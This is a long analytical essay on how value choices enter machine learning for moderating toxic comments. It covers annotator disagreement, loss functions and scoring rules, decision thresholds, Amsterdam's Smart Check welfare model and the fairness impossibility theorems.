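Disagreement among annotators does not mean that a model should reproduce every view. A forum needs one rule for everybody. If it deletes one user's joke and leaves an identical joke by someone else because different annotators were on duty, the first user has a fair complaint. Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism, but they accept that a model can still produce a single output when annotators disagree. They cite Edenberg and Wood's observation that free societies find fair terms of cooperation despite continuing disagreement about basic moral questions.

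The forum could try to avoid a common rule by giving each user a personal filter. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this still leaves the question of when personalisation is appropriate, since a personalised model could also reinforce someone's false beliefs. A personal filter would hide the mocking comment from the people it mocks but leave it visible to everyone else.

Keeping every label also preserves mistakes. If a fifth of annotators wrongly believe that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, a model that reproduces the split spreads an error that discussion could have corrected. Basile and colleagues accept that some differing labels come from inattention or negligence, and list separating these from real differences of opinion as an open problem.

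The most serious objection is that a complete record of opinions doesn't determine which ones to act on. Fleisig and colleagues find that perspectivist papers often leave open whose views should count, or whether some should count for more. They suggest a range from democratic to expert-driven labelling, with a community's own norms near the democratic end and medical questions near the expert end. Xu and Jurgens report a similar gap in tests of fairness, most of which measure how well a model predicts each group's labels without defining a fair result.

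Perspectivists can correctly answer that majority voting also involves unstated judgements about all this. That is a good reason to distrust majority labels as a default, but it gives the forum no reason to prefer a soft label, a cluster or a jury. Richer records also have drawbacks, because the forum would have to store sensitive facts about its annotators and keep asking members of mocked groups to read insults aimed at them.

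### Do these methods beat majority labels?

Whether it is better to train on majority labels or soft labels depends heavily on how researchers score the models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained the same language model on each kind of label, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first.

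| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority's answer | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Calibration error against the majority's answer (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Distance from the distribution of human answers (KL divergence, lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.487 | 0.643 |

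The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. Calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, favours majority labels for a questionable reason. It counts the majority's answer as correct, so if 62% of people say that a statement follows and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.62, the model is scored as underconfident.

The third row favours soft labels partly because the soft-label model was trained to minimise KL divergence. The last row is better evidence, as neither model was trained to optimise that measure. Kohli also tried label smoothing, a substitute that needs no extra annotators. It takes some probability from the majority's answer and spreads it evenly over all the options. This reduced the distance from the human distribution, but the correlation with human disagreement never rose above 0.489. Making a model less confident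 about everything doesn't teach it which items people disagree about. Learning this takes many annotators per item. Three annotators per item achieved 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that came from using all 100, but only 51% of the improvement in the correlation. With 20, the figures were 94% and 89%.

Ivey's team tested its method on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, scoring each model by how closely it matched each demographic group's answers. For politeness, training on separate labels for each group worked better than training on majority labels or unmerged labels, but for offensiveness, none of the methods differed significantly.

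Belay and colleagues report much larger gains from clustering. They used macro-F1, which averages a model's performance over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. On all 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, the version with one output per cluster beat the model trained on majority labels, in one case by 39 points. Some of these gains are due more to a weak baseline than to clustering. For Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech, the majority-trained model's scores of 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4 are almost exactly what a model would get by always guessing the most common category. For Yoruba sentiment, the paper gives the baseline as 51.9 in one place and 21.9 in another, and 21.9 is again the score for constant guessing. Without these four datasets, the median gain is about 3 points.

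The test labels in that study were majority labels. If a model correctly predicted that a comment would offend the minority and flagged it, this would count as an error. According to Fleisig and colleagues, most perspectivist papers have the same problem, because they keep the minority's answers in training but then grade the model on how well it agrees with the majority.

The Learning with Disagreements competition avoids this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third round, in which 15 teams worked on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and language inference. Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, each annotator's answer, or both. For irony, the organisers scored a predicted distribution by adding up its differences from the real distribution. Under this method, a model that predicted 0.1 toxic and 0.9 not toxic for the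 forum's comment would be off by 0.3 on each and score 0.6, where 0 is perfect.

The best team scored 0.422 for irony, compared with 0.518 for giving every item the same typical distribution. Predicting individuals was harder. The winner got 28.9% of annotators' irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Results were far better for paraphrase and inference, but those datasets had only four annotators, and the leading systems also used the annotators' written reasons for their labels. The three highest-ranked teams all built their distributions from predictions for individuals. One of these teams, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, asked how that person would label a new item, and added up the answers.

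The competition doesn't show whether such systems beat a model trained on majority labels, because the organisers compared them only with random guesses and the most common answer. A forum would also want to predict the reactions of users who have never labelled anything. The competition did not test this, because everyone whose answers the teams had to predict had labelled some of the training items.

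## Choosing a loss function

Suppose the forum keeps all ten severity ratings of the mocking comment (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 9, 9, 10 and 10) and trains a model on them. The model returns one number per comment, and the loss function determines which number scores best when people disagree this much. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that in prediction problems it is rarely obvious which summary of the possible outcomes to report. The forum can choose a summary explicitly, such as the average, or implicitly by choosing a loss function.

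### Four losses and ten ratings

The table gives the average loss over the ten ratings for four answers that the model might return.

| Model's answer | Squared error | Absolute error | Zero-one loss | Quantile loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 56.4 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean, which is 4. Each rating pulls the answer towards itself in proportion to how far away it is. The pulls balance at 4 because the six low ratings are a total of 22 points below it and the four high ratings are a total of 22 points above it.

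Absolute error is the distance between the answer and a rating, without squaring. Lowering the answer from 4 to 3 moves it one point closer to six ratings and one point further from the other four, so the total loss falls by 2. The loss keeps falling until the answer reaches 1, the median, which has as many ratings below it as above it.

Under zero-one loss, only an exact match counts, so the best answer is the most common rating, 0.

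Quantile loss at 0.9 adds 0.9 for every point by which the answer is too low and 0.1 for every point by which it is too high. Changing the answer from 9 to 10 lowers the total loss on the two highest ratings by 1.8 and raises it on the other eight by 0.8. The best answer is the 0.9 quantile, the lowest value with at least 90% of the ratings at or below it, which is 10 here. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reports that the literature generally recommends this type of loss for judging forecasts of a quantile.

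The answers 0 and 1 match the ratings of the six outsiders, and 10 matches the ratings given by two of the four members of the mocked group. Nobody on the panel gave a rating near 4. If the forum deletes every comment with a predicted severity of 3 or more, it will delete this one under squared error or quantile loss and keep it under the other two.

Each loss also has a weakness. The median would still be 1 if the four members had all rated the comment 2, so absolute error gives the same result for a comment that mildly annoys a minority and one that hurts them badly. The mean would differ, but raters can sway it by exaggerating, as jurors can sway a jury's average. The 0.9 quantile reflects the members' experience only because they make up 40% of the panel. If members made up 5% of a representative panel, it would be an outsider's rating.

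Some developers compromise with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but increases the penalty only linearly for large ones. The best answer for the ten ratings is about 2.3 if the loss switches at an error of 3 points, and about 3.7 if it switches at 5. The choice of switching point, which looks technical, would therefore decide whether the comment stays up.

A defender of neutral losses can reply that the loss follows from the choice of summary statistic. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) advises that when a forecast request specifies a summary, the loss should suit it. Which loss suits the median is a mathematical question, so people with opposite views on mockery can agree on the answer, though they may still disagree about whether the forum should use the median.

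### Proper scoring rules

The forum can postpone choosing a summary by having its model predict the probability of every possible rating. Anyone can then calculate the mean, the median or a quantile from these probabilities. For the simpler question of whether a comment is toxic, the model would return one probability, *q*.

The usual loss for probabilities is cross-entropy, or log loss, which the forum could also use with soft labels. If the label is "toxic", a model that assigns "toxic" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that assigns it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the recorded label approaches zero.

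Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed a rule in 1950 that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. His rule is the squared loss, applied to a predicted probability. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

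$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Absolute error lacks this property. If *p* is 0.4, predicting 0.4 gives an expected absolute error of 0.48, while predicting 0 gives 0.40. A forecaster who believed the probability was 40% would do better to report zero.

The best argument for neutral losses is that people who disagree about mockery can all prefer a true probability to a false one, and a strictly proper loss is lowest, on average, when the model predicts the true probability. Each person can then decide how probable toxicity has to be before a comment should be removed.

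The argument holds for a model that can find the true probabilities. Real models seldom can, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. Suppose half of the forum's sarcastic comments are toxic, as are 2% of the comments containing a certain code word. The two kinds of comment are equally common. Model X gives sarcastic comments the correct probability of being toxic but gives code-word comments 0.1%. Model Y is correct for code-word comments but gives sarcastic comments 60%. X has the better average Brier score because its error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with Y's 10. Y has the better cross-entropy because that loss heavily penalises near-certain predictions that turn out to be wrong. If the code word sometimes signals a threat of violence, the forum has a practical reason to prefer Y.

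The choice between proper scoring rules need not be moral. Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, relates it to how sensitive someone is to different types of graded error, and treats that sensitivity as an attitude to truth and falsehood. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, find it unclear why rationality should require anyone to minimise squared error rather than another loss. If they are right, several losses may be compatible with a concern for truth, and a developer can choose among them for moral reasons, for convenience or by habit.

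A proper loss can also openly serve somebody's interests. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) cites work by Johnstone and colleagues, who built proper scoring rules from a decision maker's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that person wants it. Two forums, one run by people who mainly fear threats and the other by people who mainly fear censorship, could each build a proper loss this way, and the two losses could favour different imperfect models.

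Hu and Kash's results show that equal weights are not a safe default either. They study models that estimate one quantity from several simpler ones, each with its own proper loss. For example, variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread, can be calculated from the average rating and the average squared rating. Suppose the forum models severity with a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. The ten ratings have a mean of 4 and a variance of 20.4, so no Poisson distribution fits both. With all the weight on the average rating, the model estimates both as 4. With all the weight on the average squared rating, it estimates both as about 5.6, closer to the true variance but further from the true mean. In Hu and Kash's simulations, increasing a weight moved the estimate steadily in one direction, and the best setting often gave one component no weight. To choose the weights,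 the forum would have to know whether it cared more about average severity or about how divided people were.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

A scoring rule gives a loss for one prediction, and training usually averages these losses, weighting every comment equally. Suppose the forum tests two models on 900 comments in standard English and 100 in African American English.

| Model | Errors, standard English | Errors, African American English | Overall error rate | Error rate in the worse group |
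|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 8.5% | 40% |
| B | 90 (10%) | 15 (15%) | 10.5% | 15% |

Model A has the lower average loss. If $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of model *f* on group *g*, a developer can instead look for the model with the smallest worst-group loss:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

By this standard, model B is better. The forum would accept 45 more mistakes about comments in standard English to avoid 25 about comments in African American English. Someone who wants the fewest total mistakes will reject that trade, and someone who gives priority to the people a filter serves worst will accept it, even if both agree on every number in the table.

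If next year's comments arrive in the same proportions, the average error rate is the right estimate of how often each model will be wrong, whatever anyone's values are. But that does not make minimizing it the right goal. The average also depends on the mix of comments the forum collected. With equal numbers of comments from the two groups and the same error rates for each, model A's average would be 22.5% and model B's 12.5%. Counting every comment equally also gives someone who posts a hundred times a day a hundred times the influence of someone who posts once. The forum could count every user equally instead.

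Worst-group loss requires somebody to define the groups, and dividing one of them by age or region may change which group is worst off. A group may also have a high loss for reasons that no model can fix. If annotators split evenly over one group's jokes, even the best model will be wrong on about half of those labels, and the worst-group loss will give developers no reason to improve results for other groups.

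A model that predicted the true probability for every comment would minimise both the average and the worst-group versions of a proper loss. The forum has to choose between them only because, with limited data and a limited model, improving predictions for one group can worsen them for another. The choice between the mean and the median, by contrast, would remain even with a perfect model.

### Whether learning itself depends on values

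So far, the forum's choice of loss has depended on what it wants the model to do. Some philosophers make the more basic argument that nobody can learn from data without relying on values. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of data fits many general conclusions. Countless filters would classify all the forum's labelled comments identically but differ on the next comment. Choosing among them requires assumptions that go beyond the data. According to the value-free ideal, these assumptions should be purely epistemic, like the virtues of theories listed by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, which include accuracy, consistency and simplicity.

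Johnson draws on Longino to argue that no firm line separates such virtues from social values, and distinguishes two arguments. The justification argument concerns the choice between virtues. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, while Longino defends novelty because accepted theories have helped to hide women's oppression. Johnson concludes that people choose either virtue for social reasons.

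The constitutive argument holds that a seemingly epistemic virtue can carry social values in a particular setting. Researchers testing the sleeping pill Ambien simplified matters by treating male metabolism as the standard, and American regulators approved the drug in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. Twenty years later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The case shows how a preference for simplicity can harm people whom a study overlooks. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and social values are inseparable, because the dose was also wrong by a purely epistemic standard, since it relied on a false assumption about women's bodies.

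One of Johnson's examples from machine learning is the loss function. Johnson writes that it ideally corresponds to the actual loss a wrong prediction causes, and that actual losses have many dimensions that reflect social and political values. This is convincing for any loss meant to measure harm, since the forum can't estimate how badly each mistake hurts its users without a view about what counts as being hurt. Cross-entropy isn't meant to measure harm, so Johnson's argument applies to it only if the developers should have taken harm into account, which depends on the model's purpose. Someone training a model to tell electrons from protons may have no harm to consider.

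Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, wants an argument that does not depend on human failings or a politically sensitive subject. She uses the no-free-lunch theorems. In their best-known form, they state that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen examples when averaged over every possible situation. Suppose the forum has labelled 90 of 100 comments, which leaves 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no labels for the other ten. Each of the ten comments is toxic in half of these sets, so any ten guesses average five correct, whether they come from an expensive model or from coin tosses.

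Dotan infers that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then also lack a purely epistemic justification, and she regards non-epistemic values as the natural source of the missing justification.

Sterkenburg argues in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) that her inference is too quick. The original theorem gives every possible situation equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the world is random and that nothing can be learned from it. Versions without this assumption still show that learning needs some assumptions, but these can be beliefs about the subject. For example, the forum has good reason to think that correcting a typo in a comment doesn't change its label. That belief helps the model generalise, and the forum would use it to make the model more accurate. A dislike of abuse, by contrast, gives the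 forum no evidence about whether the next comment is abusive.

The theorems also don't show which loss to choose. They compare algorithms after somebody has fixed a measure of error, and whether the algorithms perform equally on average depends on that measure. For example, if all whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 are equally likely, always answering 5 gives an average squared error of 10, while always answering 0 gives 35.

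Sterkenburg argues more broadly that much of algorithm design has epistemic reasons. Theorists have proved that if the set of candidate models is limited enough, and the examples are a large enough random sample, the model with the fewest training errors will probably be almost as good as the best candidate. Anyone who wants accuracy therefore has a reason to choose that model. Another example is the network Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They used the same feature detectors all over the image because a detector that is useful in one place is likely to be useful elsewhere.

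On Sterkenburg's account, the loss is part of the problem statement. The developers first decide what counts as a good prediction, and underdetermination arises only when they try to generalise from the data by that standard. This is a good reply to the claim that the need to go beyond the data forces social values into the loss. The loss is still not neutral, and Sterkenburg does not say that it is. Minimising absolute error and minimising squared error are different problems, and the forum has to decide which to solve.

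Sterkenburg also accepts that the boundary between stating a problem and solving it is blurred in practice. LeCun's team trained on squared error because zero-one loss does not suit gradient descent. They chose squared error partly for convenience, and accuracy did not require that particular substitute. The change probably mattered little for digits, because the network had a separate output for each numeral and the largest output could still indicate the most probable one. But if the forum replaced zero-one loss with squared error for a single severity score, the best answer for the mocking comment would change from 0 to 4.

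Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the social and ethical values that concern Johnson. Even if it doesn't, a loss that developers choose for convenience can determine whose opinion a model reproduces when the labels are contested. A loss can also fail to serve a purely epistemic aim. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge argues that researchers who use machine learning face a problem of matching its objectives to epistemic values, much like the better-known problem of matching them to human values in general.

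### Confining values to certain stages

Several philosophers accept that values have some role in science but try to restrict it. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey suggested that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them. Johnson considers a version of this for the reoffending score COMPAS, in which the software supplies a number and the judge makes every decision. Richard Rudner's earlier objection is that anyone who announces a probability of 30% has accepted the claim that 30% is right, and may be mistaken. Defenders reply that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a claim. Johnson grants that software may come closer than people to updating probabilities strictly by the rules, but cites evidence that risk scores sway judges rather than only informing them. Under Jeffrey's proposal, developers must also still choose a proper loss, and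 for an imperfect model that choice affects which probabilities will be furthest from the truth.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* surveys ways to separate legitimate from illegitimate influences of values on machine learning. It finds that the most common view, especially among engineers, is that any value may shape a model as long as performance does not suffer. This rule can't be used to judge the choice of a loss function, because a loss function defines good performance. For example, if model A performs better than model B on average but worse for the group that A serves less well, which model counts as better depends on how much weight the loss gives that group.

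Heather Douglas proposes restricting the role values play, rather than the stage at which they enter. Values may help set how much evidence a claim needs, but they must not count as evidence for or against it. By analogy, the forum may give mistakes about threats extra weight in training, but it must not label a comment a threat because its moderators want it removed. This rules out wishful thinking, but the forum must still decide how much extra weight to give those mistakes.

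The survey's test is whether a model is adequate for its purpose, given its users, methods and background conditions. Squared error could pass if the forum wants to estimate the total offence a comment will cause, since the mean multiplied by the number of readers gives that total. A high quantile would be better for warning readers how badly some people may react. The test helps once the forum has chosen one of these purposes.

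Ratti and Russo (2024), in *Science and values*, argue that methods can promote some values over others whatever the reasons for choosing them. A developer might have a respectable epistemic reason for choosing absolute error, such as that a few extreme ratings are often typing mistakes. But on the forum's panel, the extreme ratings came from the four people the comment mocks, and absolute error would give their ratings less influence than squared error would.

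## Setting the costs of errors and the fairness criterion

Even if a model returns the true probability that a comment is toxic, the forum still has to decide how high that probability must be before it deletes the comment. Engineers call this cut-off the decision threshold. Wherever the forum sets it, the forum may delete a harmless comment (a false alarm) or leave a toxic one up (a miss).

### From two costs to a threshold

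Let *p* be the probability that a comment is toxic, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Deleting the comment is a mistake only if it is harmless, so deletion has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$. Keeping it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Deletion is the cheaper option when $(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M$, which rearranges to

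$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

Suppose the model gives the comment that mocks a social group a score of 0.4, and that this score is the chance that the comment breaks a rule, not the share of people who object to it. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for removal is 0.5 and the comment stays up. If leaving up a comment that breaks a rule is twice as bad as removing one that doesn't, the threshold drops to one third, so the comment is removed.

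Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and points out that it can be rational to act as if the less likely answer were true. In one of his examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

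Elkan's formula for the decision threshold is easy to misapply. In a tutorial for scikit-learn, a popular software library, accepting a bad borrower is assumed to cost five times as much as rejecting a good one. It cites Elkan for a threshold of 1/5, but his formula gives 1/6. The tutorial rightly adds that the rule is safe only if the model's probabilities are calibrated and the data are representative.

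A developer who never thinks about costs still sets them, because standard learning methods maximise accuracy, which implies a threshold of 50% and therefore equal costs. The Prindle Institute (2021) describes an argument by Karaca that whoever builds a model has to make a moral judgement about its errors, either by weighting them or by leaving them equal. Reasonable people can differ widely about the weights. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly classing someone as high-risk, which correspond to thresholds of 28% and about 6%. In the Florida data she analyses, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so a threshold of 6% would probably put most defendants in the high-risk class.

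Developers can apply the costs after training, by moving the threshold, or during training, by giving some examples more weight. Elkan recommends moving the threshold, because changing the balance of the training data has little effect on some standard algorithms. Moving the threshold also keeps the value judgement visible, because it leaves the model's scores unchanged. If the forum instead halved the weight of harmless comments in training, an ideal model would score the mocking comment at 0.57 instead of 0.4. A moderator who read 0.57 as the chance of a violation would overestimate that chance, because the score also reflects how much the forum wants to avoid misses.

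### Jeffrey's reply to the argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner made the general case in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work, not only as citizens who choose topics or apply results. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

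Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The evidence of safety may be strong enough for monkeys but not for children, so a single verdict on the batch cannot suit both. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own costs. Elkan's advice to train first and apply the costs afterwards likewise separates estimating probabilities from weighing costs.

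Rudner objected that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted a claim, and Jeffrey counted this among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

A more damaging answer to Jeffrey is that the evidence from which scientists calculate the probability can itself depend on value judgements. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last round, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline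 growth cancerous risks needless regulation, while one who calls them all harmless risks public health. Hiding which rats had received dioxins would not have solved the problem, because liver damage gave away the higher doses. Regulators who receive only a probability based on these counts cannot tell how the pathologists treated the doubtful slides.

A forum's annotators face the same choice whenever they label a borderline comment. A follower of Jeffrey could ask them to label such comments "borderline" and report results with those comments counted either way. This would work when such choices are few, but a large dataset may involve hundreds. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a similar middle position, arguing that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal where their methods add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result.

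Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that practical constraints force value judgements on scientists who advise governments. For example, they often have to translate their findings for the people they advise. Gregor Betz defended value-free science by pointing to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel has to translate its claims too. If the forum showed its moderators "medium risk" instead of 0.4, somebody would have to decide where "medium" begins, and the costs of the two mistakes would be relevant again.

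Jeffrey also assumed that there would be a single probability to hand over. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on a method that selects some features of a case and turns them into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they grouped her with women who had the same genetic mutation. If they had grouped her differently, they would have given her a different figure. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) warns that presenting a model's output as a person's true risk hides this choice, which may be hard to justify to that person.

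Scores are still useful. Höltgen shows that someone who acts on them can correctly predict the total benefit or harm if the predictions are calibrated, meaning they add up to the number of events that occur. Of 100 comments with a score of 0.4, about 40 should be toxic. But calibration has to hold separately for cases with different stakes. If a model scores threats too low and mild insults too high, the errors may cancel in the total, but a forum that cares most about threats will still underestimate the harm it allows.

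Jeffrey's reply therefore suits a model whose calibrated scores go to several users with different aims. A forum for schoolchildren and a forum for satirists could share one set of toxicity scores and choose different thresholds, provided that both accept the definition of "toxic" used to label the data. The reply doesn't apply to a system that turns the score into a yes or no before anyone sees it.

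### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a system of that kind, called Smart Check. Design work began in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to send fewer people to investigators, find a higher proportion of faulty applications and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

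The city let journalists audit the model, and Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Developers had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was subjective. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. More than 50% of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Smart Check flagged every applicant who scored above 0.56.

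At face value, a threshold of 0.56 treats a false alarm as about 1.3 times as bad as a miss. But a model trained on data with too many positive cases gives scores that are too high. Elkan provides a correction for this. If *b* is the share of positive cases in training and *b′* the share in practice, a score *s* becomes a corrected probability *s′*, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

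With *b* = 0.5 and *b′* = 0.07, a score of 0.56 becomes a probability of about 9%. Setting the threshold at 9% means treating a miss as roughly ten times as bad as a false alarm, which hardly fits the aim of investigating fewer people. A city can change its priorities by accident in this way. The estimate is rough because 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share that deserved investigation, and because the correction assumes that faulty applications look the same in both sets of data.

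In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, had more often affected Dutch nationals and women.

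The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among investigation-worthy applicants, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the other applicants. Since errors on examples with higher weights count for more in training, the model now learned as though a false alarm about a non-Western applicant were worse than one about a Western applicant. In tests, the two groups' shares of false alarms became almost equal. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew.

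The city then tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The auditors suspected that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags, but they had no simple explanation for the reversal. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city went back to using caseworkers, whose biases it had measured but not corrected.

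*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, stresses that Smart Check only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided. This resembles Jeffrey's division of labour, but the model gave employees a label, "research-worthy" or not, and the threshold behind it had already largely determined whom they would investigate.

### Four comparisons of the same model

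Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for non-Dutch and Dutch applicants in several ways.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
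| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The second, third and fourth rows divide the same mistakes by different totals. Dutch applicants were less likely to be flagged, but their flags were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch were labelled "investigation-worthy". This difference in base rates helps explain why the comparisons disagree.

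Every row except the first also depends on the label. If investigators judged non-Dutch applications more harshly, some of the flags counted as correct were false alarms, and the actual false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants was above 33.33%. This error would not show up in any fairness measure calculated from the same labels.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The best-known conflict of this kind concerns COMPAS, the reoffending score. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been classed as high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk classification was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be expected. Within any group, let *p* be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people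 who really are positive, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the share of positive people whom the instrument misses. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV is the same in two groups but *p* differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes an exception for instruments that make no false positives. (There is also a useless exception, an instrument whose flags are always wrong.)

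The theorem allows any two of the three quantities to match between groups. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group deserve investigation, and 40 of 100 in another. A model flags 16 people correctly and 4 wrongly in the first group, and 24 correctly and 6 wrongly in the second. In both groups, it flags 10% of the people it should leave alone, and 20% of its flags are wrong. But it misses 73% of the people it should flag in the first group and 40% in the second.

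Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that have not yet been cut at a threshold. They consider three conditions:

1. Within each group, a fraction *v* of the people with score *v* are positive (calibration).
2. Negative people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Positive people have the same average score in both groups.

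All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If negative people average *x* and positive people average *y*, then

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}$$

Conditions 2 and 3 make the right-hand side the same for both groups, while unequal base rates make the left-hand side different. The equation can then hold for both groups only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. A second theorem extends the result to approximate fairness. If all three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. Neither theorem depends on how the scores are produced, so both also apply to scores that caseworkers assign.

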